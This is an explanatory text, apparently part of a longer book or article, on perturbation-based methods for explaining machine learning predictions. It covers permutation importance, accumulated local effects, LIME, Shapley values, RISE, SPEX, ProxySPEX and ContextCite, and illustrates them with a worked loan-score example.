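In the lender's records, people with a job score 6 and people without one score 0, a difference of 6 points. Partial dependence gives 3.5 because it also averages in scores for people with a job and high debt and for people with no job and low debt, and the lender has never had an applicant of either kind. The additive fit to the loan score also gave the job 3.5 points, but under the assumption that all four combinations of job and debt were equally common.

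The observed 6 points don't measure the job's effect any better, because people with jobs also have low debt. The same comparison would also give debt 6 points. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) likens this to a well-known error in regression, where leaving out a relevant variable shifts its effect onto the remaining variables.

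### Predictions where there is no data

The missing combinations are off-distribution, like some of the applicants that TREPAN generates. They cause no problem when the model is a fixed formula, but a trained model's predictions for them may be almost arbitrary. This problem affects every method that changes one feature and keeps the others fixed.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested how correlation between features affects permutation importance, using artificial data where they knew each feature's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time and averaged the results over 50 simulations. When the features were independent, permutation importance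 ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When two of the features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, those two ranked above the other three features of equal weight in the forests and networks, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for the linear models stayed the same.

Each tree in a forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases that fall in the same leaf. If two features nearly always rise together, no training case combines a high value of one with a low value of the other, but shuffling creates many such cases. In some trees they land in a leaf with cases where both features are high, and in others with cases where both are low. The prediction can therefore change a lot even when the shuffled feature has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail in another way. Hooker and Mentch found that networks trained on similar data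 made widely different predictions in regions with no training data.

Linear models did well here partly because the true relationship was a straight line. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to a classic dataset of 506 house values in Boston. The model predicted well on ordinary test cases, but it predicted a price of about minus $1 million for one altered version of a house worth $8,800. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the average squared error by about 220, while the variance of the house values was only 84.

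### Repairs that change the question

Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives to plain shuffling. An analyst can train a new model, either without the column or with the column shuffled, and measure how much worse it predicts. The third option is to keep the original model but draw each new value from those that are plausible given the rest of the row. In their simulation, all three gave about the same ranking of the inputs. They are slower than plain shuffling because each needs another model, a requirement stated in the title of the 2021 journal version, written with Zhou: "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

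The choice also affects results on real data. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, ordinary permutation importance ranked temperature among the important features. When Hooker and Mentch retrained the forest with the temperature column shuffled, temperature was quite unimportant, presumably because other columns, such as the season, carry much of the same information.

That result would not show that the original forest ignored temperature. In the lender's records, a model retrained without the job column can use debt and predict just as well, so the job column's importance is zero. Debt's importance is zero for the same reason, yet a model with neither column would be useless. Hooker and Mentch advise removing correlated features together as well as one at a time, which would show that the model needs at least one of these columns.

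Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling. They first convert each column to a bell-shaped scale according to the rank of its values, then predict the column being tested from all the others. They shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original units. They prove that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence among the features has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula.

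Borgonovo and colleagues reran Hooker and Mentch's test. When the features are independent, a perfect model gives each feature of weight 1 an importance of 0.1667. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, they put the correct value for each at 0.0332, because each adds little information beyond the other. Plain shuffling still gave values near 0.1667 for linear models and neural networks, and higher values for forests. Restricted shuffling gave values close to 0.0332 for linear models and neural networks, but its results for forests were more variable.

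The two teams disagree, however, on what counts as correct. Hooker and Mentch judge the rankings by the weights in the formula, so they count the linear model's unchanged ranking as a success. Borgonovo and colleagues count the same result as an error, because they want to measure only what a feature adds to the others. Both teams agree that the forests' inflated scores are wrong.

On the Boston data, restricted shuffling cut the importance of large-lot zoning from about 220 to 0.72. A second correction by the same team, which replaces the column with an artificial copy, cut it only to 54. Nobody knows the true figure for real houses, and the wide gap between the two results is a reason to distrust the exact numbers. Restricting the shuffling made much less difference for a random forest on the same data.

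An analyst can also check whether plain shuffling is safe before spending computation on a repair. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) adds a column of random numbers to the table and trains a forest. It then shuffles each column in turn and measures how far the altered rows lie from the training cases in the same leaves. Shuffling the random column is harmless, so if another column produces markedly larger distances, shuffling it may be unsafe. In one simulation with two groups of three correlated features and two independent features, plain shuffling ranked the independent features last, whereas shuffling that respected the correlations ranked them first. The test flagged the six correlated features. It works poorly on wide tables because distances become more alike as columns are added, and it began to miss correlated features at column counts far below the thousands common in genetics.

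### Adding up small steps

Accumulated local effects, Apley's alternative to partial dependence, avoid large changes altogether. To plot the effect of income, for example, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Divide the range of incomes into narrow intervals, each containing about the same number of people.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model with income at the top of the interval and again at the bottom, leaving the other features alone, and take the difference.
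3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest income to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

In symbols, before the shift:

ALE(v) = Σₖ average of [f(zₖ, other features) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features)]

The sum runs over the intervals up to v. The two ends of interval k are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ, and each average covers only the people in that interval. Each person's income changes only a little, so the altered cases remain realistic.

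Taking differences also keeps the effects of other features out of the curve. Suppose a model predicts x₁ + x₂², and the two features are nearly equal in every case. The difference for one step in x₁ is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, so x₂ cancels out and the steps add up to the correct straight line. Apley trained a 100-leaf tree on 200 such cases. Accumulated local effects recovered both the straight line for x₁ and the curve for x₂. Partial dependence was far off at low values, where it averaged in predictions from a region with no data. In 50 repetitions with neural networks, accumulated local effects were close to the truth every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to use.

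The method also needs less computation than partial dependence. It runs the model twice per person, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence runs it once per person for every value plotted. On census records of 30,162 people, one plot took about 9 seconds, compared with 9 minutes for partial dependence. The two methods' plots were nearly identical on those records, so correlated features do not always distort partial dependence.

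Accumulated local effects need a feature with many values. A yes-or-no feature allows only one step, which includes everyone, so the method would give the job in the loan example 3.5 points, just as partial dependence does. Strong interactions are also a problem. If a model multiplies two correlated features, x₁x₂, partial dependence shows a flat line for x₁ and accumulated local effects show a U-shaped curve. Apley doubts that either curve is more meaningful and advises looking at the two features together.

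### What goes in the gap

Most models need a value for every feature, so an analyst can remove one only by putting something else in its place. For the applicant with both features, in the records where half have both and half have neither, the choice of replacement value settles the answer:

| Replacement for the steady job | Resulting score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 5 |
| The average, half a job | 3.5 | 2.5 |
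| Values drawn from all applicants | 6 or 1, on average 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Values drawn from applicants with low debt | 6 | 0 |

Replacing an input with zero assumes that zero means absence. Zero can mean that an applicant has no job, but a blood pressure of zero doesn't mean that the reading is missing, and a black patch in a photograph may look like an object. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that blanking out part of a tissue slide creates a shape that is not tissue and distorts the result. An average avoids extreme values but may not match any real case, such as when it gives an applicant half a job. Blurring part of a picture keeps its colours and rough outlines, so it removes what the model uses only if the model relies on finer detail.

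Drawing values from all applicants uses only real values but ignores which values occur together. Drawing them from similar applicants keeps the combinations realistic if the analyst can estimate which values are plausible given all the others. This is hard when there are many features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also discusses training a separate model for every subset of features, which avoids replacing values, but the number of models doubles with each additional feature.

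A feature can be set independently of the others or sampled given their values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance scores based on the two approaches often differ drastically when features are highly correlated.

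A simpler loan score, 6A, shows why. Debt is not in the formula, so changing an applicant's debt never changes the score. But in the lender's records, every applicant with low debt has a job, so learning that an applicant has low debt raises her expected score from 3 to 6. Sampling given the other features therefore attributes an influence to debt that it doesn't have in the formula. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses almost the same example to argue that explanations should set features independently.

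Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that it depends on what the explanation is for. In one test, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club records and used each kind of Shapley value to rank the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default. They then set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from Shapley values calculated by setting features independently. This is nearly guaranteed for logistic regression, because that ranking puts first the features that change the model's weighted sum most when replaced by their averages. Still, it means that an applicant who wants to know what to change should get that kind of explanation.

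In their other test, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The trained model tended to use one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest, even though the ignored genes might include the one that affected the response. Sampling genes conditional on the others spread the credit across each group, and the resulting ranking identified more of the 40. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by training a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, so the analyst can sometimes fix the model instead of the explanation.

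A method that credits features the model does not use could help an auditor look for proxies. Chen and colleagues built a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they sampled replacement values conditional on the other features, body mass index also received credit, although it was not in the model. The same method could show that a score calculated without race still carries information about race.

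### Filling holes in photographs

For photographs, an image generator can sample from similar cases by filling the hidden area with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tested this with LIME, which hides random sets of patches and fits a weighted sum to the model's responses. They used a photograph that the model should recognise as a sticking plaster. With each of eight simple replacement colours, including black and various averages, LIME failed to rank the plaster as the most important patch. It ranked the plaster first when a generator called LaMa filled the hidden areas instead. A plain colour can fail if it resembles what it covers, or if the outline of the patch reveals the object.

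Lindl and colleagues measured realism by how differently an image network responds to real and altered pictures, with lower scores meaning more realism. LaMa's fill-ins scored 6.7 and patches of average colour scored 30.5. An older generator scored 56.5, so generated content can be less realistic than a flat patch.

LaMa sometimes restored the object that had been removed. In a photograph of three rose hips, a thin rim of red remained around the hole, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. This was a reasonable sample of what usually goes with the rest of the picture, but the analyst couldn't use it to learn how the model would respond without the rose hips. Widening the hole by a few pixels hid the rim, so LaMa painted background instead, and the model's confidence fell sharply.

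Filling the holes with LaMa instead of the average colour improved the explanations only modestly. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 photographs to the region that the explanation highlighted and measured how confidently the model still recognised it. Their score, where lower is better, averaged −1.82 for LaMa with holes widened by three pixels and −1.63 for average colour. The scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than a point, and widening the holes by eight pixels removed most of LaMa's advantage. Repeated runs agreed with each other slightly less when using LaMa (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

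How a picture is revealed can matter as much as what fills its hidden parts. One experiment compared photographs of the same object against different backgrounds, revealing both gradually from a blank start and recording how far apart the model's outputs were. Changing only the way the photographs were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The part of the response in the same direction as the final difference hardly changed. Most of the rise came from the rest of the response, including in pairs for which the model's final outputs were almost the same. A large response to a half-hidden picture is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the background when given the whole picture.

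### Effects on the output and causes in the world

A probe changes one input and holds the others fixed, so any difference in the output is an effect of that change. Janzing and colleagues point out that this effect can be found without knowing how the features affect one another in the real world. The only causal assumption is that the model computes its output from its inputs.

A feature can affect the prediction without having the same effect in the world, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. Innani and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a region of a tissue slide influences the prediction from whether it is medically meaningful.

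A probe may not even predict how the score will change when a person's circumstances change. For an applicant with no job and high debt, changing only the job input, A, from 0 to 1 adds 2 points. If she actually finds a job and pays off her debt from her wages, her score rises by 6. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes such indirect effects and separates them from direct ones, but the analyst has to specify that jobs reduce debt, since the model doesn't contain that information. To learn whether the job would also make her more likely to repay, the lender would need evidence from borrowers.

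## How are many changed inputs combined into one explanation?

Removing one feature at a time double-counts the interaction term 3AB in the loan score 2A + B + 3AB, once for the steady job (A) and once for low debt (B). It also makes a job and a guarantor both look useless when either would be enough for approval. Both problems arise because the method only tests inputs with a single feature missing.

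LIME, Shapley values, RISE and ProxySPEX hide many different sets of features, run the model on each altered input and combine the outputs. They differ mainly in how they combine them. For an applicant with a steady job and low debt, with zero as the replacement value, there are only four versions to run:

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Steady job | 2 |
| Low debt | 1 |
| Both | 6 |

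### Fitting a short linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, which explains one prediction with a surrogate that only has to be right for similar inputs. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered versions, each keeping a random selection of the parts. Missing words disappear, and missing patches turn grey.
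3. Run the model on every version and record its output.
4. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Pick a small number of parts, K, and fit a weighted sum of those parts to the outputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

The sum runs over the altered versions z. D is the distance from z to the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME runs a lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most slopes to zero, then refits the model on the remaining parts without the penalty.

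The 2016 blog post *LIME* gives the example of a random forest that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 92.4% accuracy. The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. In LIME's explanation, two words from the message's header, "Host" and "NNTP", accounted for 0.26 of that, and deleting both did lower the probability to about 0.31. Another header word, "Posting", appeared in a fifth of the training messages but in only two about Christianity. The forest had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy on messages from the same source could not reveal.

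Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, no list of patches will explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro". A weighted sum may also fit the model badly even close to the original input, though an analyst can measure this by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's recorded outputs.

### The weighting is part of the answer

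If all four versions of the loan applicant count equally, the best linear fit is −0.75 + 3.5A + 2.5B, the same as the additive fit to the whole loan table. It is off by 0.75 for each version. The squared errors add up to 2.25, compared with 20.75 for a model that always predicts the average, so the linear fit's R² (the share of the variation it reproduces) is 1 − 2.25/20.75, or about 0.89.

Suppose instead that each hidden feature halves a version's weight. The original then has weight 1, the two versions with one feature hidden have weight ½ each, and the version with both hidden has weight ¼. The best fit becomes −1.33 + 4A + 3B. A steady job is now worth 4 points instead of 3.5, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

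| Each hidden feature multiplies the weight by | Slope for the job | Slope for low debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| ½ | 4 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 4.73 | 3.73 |
| almost 0 | 5 | 4 |

The job adds 5 points when debt is low and 2 when it is high, and the slope is a weighted average of the two. As the weights on changed inputs fall, the low-debt case dominates, and the slopes approach the drops from occlusion. The halved weights do make the surrogate more accurate near the original input, where it is meant to be accurate. It predicts 5.67 for the applicant, whose score is 6, compared with 5.25 under equal weights. But there is no natural definition of "close to the original" that would tell an analyst which row to report.

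### Why two runs can disagree

An analyst can run the model on every modified version of an input with two features, but an image divided into 20 patches has about a million versions. LIME therefore uses a sample of them, and a second run draws a different sample, so the explanation can change. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method and cites six papers that make it.

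Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on breast cancer data and explained the same prediction 100 times, with 1,000 altered cases and five selected features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. The lasso adds to this instability because, when two features are almost equally useful, a small change in the sample determines which one is selected.

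For images, *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced much of the instability to the weights. In one photograph, two runs with 16,384 samples each highlighted largely different patches, and less than 40% of the patches that either run chose were chosen by both. At LIME's default width for images, 0.25, each hidden patch divides a sample's weight by about nine million. If LIME keeps or hides each of 20 patches by a coin flip, a typical sample hides ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one sample in 50,000 hides fewer than two patches, so a run of 16,384 will usually contain none. The fit then depends on the few samples that happen to hide the least, and the version of LIME studied there also penalises large slopes, which pulls all the slopes towards zero.

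Tan, Tian and Li address this by building the weights into the sampling. In the loan example, halving the weight for each hidden feature is equivalent to keeping each feature with probability ⅔ and counting all samples equally. The slopes are still 4 and 3, but no samples are wasted. They prove that their version converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples. However, it doesn't fix a badly chosen width. At a width of 0.25, their formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999, so nearly every sample would be the untouched photograph.

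In S-LIME, Zhou and colleagues instead use a statistical test to set the sample size. The lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with the remaining error. Before each choice, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates whether the same one would be chosen in a new run. If the lead is too small, it calculates how many more samples are needed and starts again. The user has to set a maximum sample size, because no number of samples can separate two features that matter equally.

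Each added sample requires another run of the model, and these runs take up most of LIME's time. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that cutting the number of runs is the best way to speed LIME up, but also makes repeated explanations less consistent. BayLIME uses prior knowledge to make them more consistent, though wrong priors can bias the method, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos warn in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). Another variant, DLIME, uses real training cases instead of random samples, so it gives the same explanation each time. However, it may approximate the model badly where training cases are few, according to *OptiLIME* (2020).

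LIME is more unstable on some tasks than on others. On the photographs that Lindl and colleagues tested, for example, repeated runs agreed quite well. But a stable explanation can still be arbitrary, as in the table above, where each row of slopes would be the same in every run.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley values don't require choosing a kernel width. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a prediction, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output with every feature present and its output with none.

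Imagine adding the features one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes when it arrives. The loan applicant has only two possible orders:

| Order | Steady job adds | Low debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 2 | 4 |
| Low debt first | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the score of 6. The job is worth 2 points by itself and low debt is worth 1, and they split the 3 interaction points equally. For the applicant with a job and a guarantor, whichever comes first gets all the credit for the approval, so each gets half on average instead of zero.

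With d features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, usually called axioms:

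- Efficiency (also called completeness): the values add up to the whole difference being explained.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features, which means over a million outputs for 20 features. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for getting the values with less computation. An analyst can sample some of the orders in which features are added and average over those. For ensembles of trees, TreeSHAP computes the values from the structure of the trees, so it needs access to the model's internals.

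KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box and works much like LIME. It hides random sets of features, fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and reads off the slopes. Tan, Tian and Li give its weight for a version that keeps k of the d features:

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With ten features, a version that keeps either nine or one has a weight of 0.1, while a version that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. So KernelSHAP gives nearly empty inputs as much weight as nearly intact ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to the intact ones. If k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the fit must match the outputs for those two versions exactly. For the loan applicant, this forces the constant to be 0 and the slopes to add up to 6. The other two versions have equal weights, and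 the best-fitting slopes are again 3.5 and 2.5.

Shapley values always match the slopes of the equal-weight fit when there are only two features, but they can differ when there are more. If a model gives 12 points only to applicants who have all three of its features, each feature has a Shapley value of 4 but an equal-weight slope of 3, because the other two features are both present in only a quarter of the versions. The equal-weight slopes are known as Banzhaf values, after another rule from game theory.

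Shapley values are also not meant to predict the model's output when some inputs are hidden. In the loan example, they would predict 0, 3.5, 2.5 and 6. These predictions are exact for applicants with neither or both features, but 1.5 points off for those with only one, and the R² falls from 0.89 to 0.78. Predictions can be much worse for long texts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which SHAP had an R² below zero, meaning that its predictions for masked texts were less accurate than using the average output every time.

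### What the axioms leave open

The axioms say how to divide v among the features but not how to define v(S), the output when the other features are absent. Take the lender's records from earlier, in which half the applicants have both a steady job and low debt and half have neither. These are the Shapley values for the same applicant, with a score of 6, under four replacement values:

| Replacement for absent features | Score with both absent | Steady job | Low debt |
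|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The average (half a job, half of low debt) | 2.25 | 2.125 | 1.625 |
| Values drawn from all applicants | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Values drawn from applicants who share the features kept | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. In the last row, the job and low debt are equally important because, in these records, each can be inferred from the other. If the lender compares the applicant with someone else who has a job and low debt, both values are zero. Sarpong and Commey think the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in the method.

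Even under the dummy axiom, an input that the model doesn't use can receive credit. The simpler score 6A doesn't include debt, but drawing replacement values from similar applicants gives low debt 1.5 points. This doesn't break the axiom, because learning that someone has low debt changes v.

The axioms also take the list of features as given. Suppose the lender records low debt as two columns, low card debt and no overdue loans, and the score counts debt as low only if both hold. The same applicant still scores 6, but the 3 points from the interaction are now split among three features instead of two. The job's value falls from 3.5 to 3, and the two debt columns get 1.5 each. With text, the analyst always has to choose what counts as a feature, which could be a token, word, sentence or whole document.

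Choices of this kind help explain why different methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist so that published studies state the assumptions behind their numbers. (Some conflicts would remain whatever people reported, because no method can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.)

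### Averaging random masks over a picture

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, dispenses with the regression. It draws a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and keeps or hides each cell at random. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with a small random shift, so that the mask has soft edges and does not always divide the picture in the same places. After running the model on several thousand masked pictures, it gives each pixel j the value

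importance of j = Σ (output for mask i × visibility of j in mask i) / (N × p)

where N is the number of masks and p is the average visibility of a pixel. This is roughly the model's average output when pixel j is visible.

In the loan example, the average score is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 with the job visible and (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 with low debt visible. These averages rank the features, but their sum has no meaning, and a feature with no effect would score 2.25, the overall average, instead of zero. Subtracting the average score with the feature hidden (0.5 for the job and 1 for low debt) gives 3.5 and 2.5, the slopes of the equal-weight fit. RISE's heat maps are therefore closely related to LIME's, but only the differences between areas are informative.

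Most random masks test combinations that reveal little. TRACE, the method Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, instead searches for a fixed number of regions, out of about 64, that together best preserve the model's answer. It samples many masks of that size, keeps the best, makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round, and repeats. This lets it find regions that matter only in combination, which a search that adds one region at a time can miss.

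Gu and colleagues report that search methods of this kind beat RISE and similar methods on tests that reveal or remove regions in order of importance. This is partly because the search optimises much the same quantity as the tests measure. Two small models that answer questions about pictures sometimes gave answers that included objects that were not there. A single mask from TRACE corrected 94% of these errors in one model and 96% in the other.

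### Scoring a language model on masked text

All these methods need a number to explain, and a language model produces text. If the model is a classifier, the analyst can use its score for the class it chose. For a one-word answer, the difference between the log-probabilities of "true" and "false" will do. For a longer answer, the usual choice is the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads the altered text:

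P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The model only scores the answer it has already given, so the explanation is about why that exact wording was likely. If hiding a sentence makes the model assign a higher probability to a paraphrase with the same meaning, the original answer's score falls, just as it would if the sentence had supplied the content.

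Analysts can hide words by deleting them, which may join unrelated fragments, or by replacing them with placeholders. Either way, a text with half its words missing is unlike the text the model was trained on. Hiding whole sentences leaves something closer to ordinary text, but cannot show which words within a sentence mattered.

### Finding groups of words that work together

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are favourable only as a pair. A method that gives each word one number has to credit them separately, which suggests that "fails" is praise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for explanations that include interactions between words. Such interactions are hard to find because there are so many candidates. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five.

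SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX both describe the model's response to masking with Fourier coefficients. Each group of features T has one:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S of features that a mask can keep, and |S ∩ T| is how many members of T are in S. An output counts positively if the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and negatively if it keeps an odd number. For the pair of job and low debt, this gives

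F(job, low debt) = (0 − 2 − 1 + 6)/4 = 0.75

This equals the error that the equal-weight linear fit left in every row. The coefficient for the empty group is 2.25, the average score. The coefficients for the job and low debt are −1.75 and −1.25 respectively, which are half of the slopes 3.5 and 2.5 with the sign reversed. Together the four coefficients reproduce the loan score exactly.

The squares of the coefficients, excluding the empty group's, add up to the variance of the outputs. An analyst who keeps only the largest coefficients therefore knows how much fidelity each one contributes. The pair accounts for 0.75² out of 5.19, or 11% of the variance, which is the share that the linear fit, with its R² of 0.89, leaves unexplained. The pair's coefficient cannot be recovered from the Shapley values, because a lender whose score was simply 3.5A + 2.5B, with no interaction, would give this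 applicant the same ones.

SPEX relies on only a few groups having large coefficients. It chooses its masks so that the outputs yield a few hundred totals, each the sum of many coefficients, with at most one large coefficient in most totals. To find which group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with certain words switched from kept to hidden or the reverse. A group's contribution changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words, so after enough switches, the pattern of signs identifies the group. Because the small coefficients add noise to the totals, SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal.

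Kang and colleagues used SPEX on texts with up to about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for finding interactions between features were limited to about 20. For one question that required combining facts from several articles, SPEX identified the three sentences, out of 128, that human annotators had marked as necessary.

SPEX was also tested on GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, using an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original puzzle, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed more of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley" than to any other words. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", worked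 against the right answer as a group of four. This fits the idea that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered text, though one example cannot establish that.

### Letting boosted trees do the search

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find groups of up to five among 100 features, which is too much computation for large models. Butler and colleagues noticed that the important groups tend to be nested. If a group of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. They took the groups with the largest coefficients that SPEX had found in 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images, and removed one member from each group. More than 80% of the time, the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest.

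Boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning this pattern, because a tree that has split on one word can refine the result by splitting on another. ProxySPEX uses them as follows:

1. Hide random sets of words, run the language model on each masked text, and record the score.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the score from the list of words that were kept.
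3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded scores if this improves predictions.

The third step computes a tree's coefficients from the values at its leaves, so it needs no further runs of the language model. For example, suppose a tree splits the loan applicants by job and then by debt. Among those without a job, the two leaf values are 0 and 1, and half their difference is 0.5. Among those with a job, the values are 2 and 6, and half their difference is 2. The coefficient for the pair of job and debt is half the difference between 0.5 and 2, or 0.75. For an ensemble, ProxySPEX adds up each coefficient across all the trees.

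Butler and colleagues tested it on four datasets:

| Task | Features | Number per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging movie reviews | Words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| Answering questions from several articles (HotpotQA) | Sentences | 64–128 | A small Llama model |
| Answering questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | Words | 256–512 | A small Llama model |
| Matching pictures to captions (MS-COCO) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

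The ProxySPEX paper measured R² on 1,000 new masked versions of each example. It calls this faithfulness, but it is a measure of fidelity. ProxySPEX scored about 20% higher on average than a lasso with one slope per feature. As the number of runs grew, the lasso stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, as one would expect if the lasso's remaining error came from interactions. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster for the reviews and five times faster for the pictures, because training the trees also takes time.

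Explaining one prediction still takes many runs, between about 4,000 and 16,000 in the tests for a review of 256 words. The trees can also miss interactions that are not nested. In a simulation where groups of five features mattered but none of their subsets did, boosted trees did poorly. CART's greedy splits have the same weakness. A list of 200 coefficients, many of them for groups of words, is also a lot to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than a score for each word.

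TabDistill avoids that last problem by keeping only a few of SPEX's groups.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt, and users may want to know which passages an answer came from. Many systems can cite sources, but a citation only shows that a passage supports the answer, and the model may have got the answer elsewhere. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify the passages that caused the answer. A passage can cause an answer without supporting it, as when a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer.

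ContextCite is close to LIME without the distance weights. It deletes about half of the sentences at random, computes the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It converts each probability p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a weighted sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It then fits a lasso to the log odds, which gives each sentence a slope. To explain one statement within a long answer, ContextCite computes the probability of only that statement, given the text before it.

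A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the lasso needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as deleting those chosen by the models' attention weights, by similarity of meaning or by removing sentences one at a time.

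Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that a linear surrogate is often quite faithful. This seems to conflict with the ProxySPEX results, especially as both teams used HotpotQA with sentences as features. Their different measures of success may partly explain the conflict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the surrogate ranks masked contexts in the right order, while Butler and colleagues used R², which also depends on the size of the errors. The linear fit to the loan score ranks all four versions correctly, so it would get a perfect score for ranking, but its R² is only 0.89. The right order may be enough for finding the main sources of an answer.

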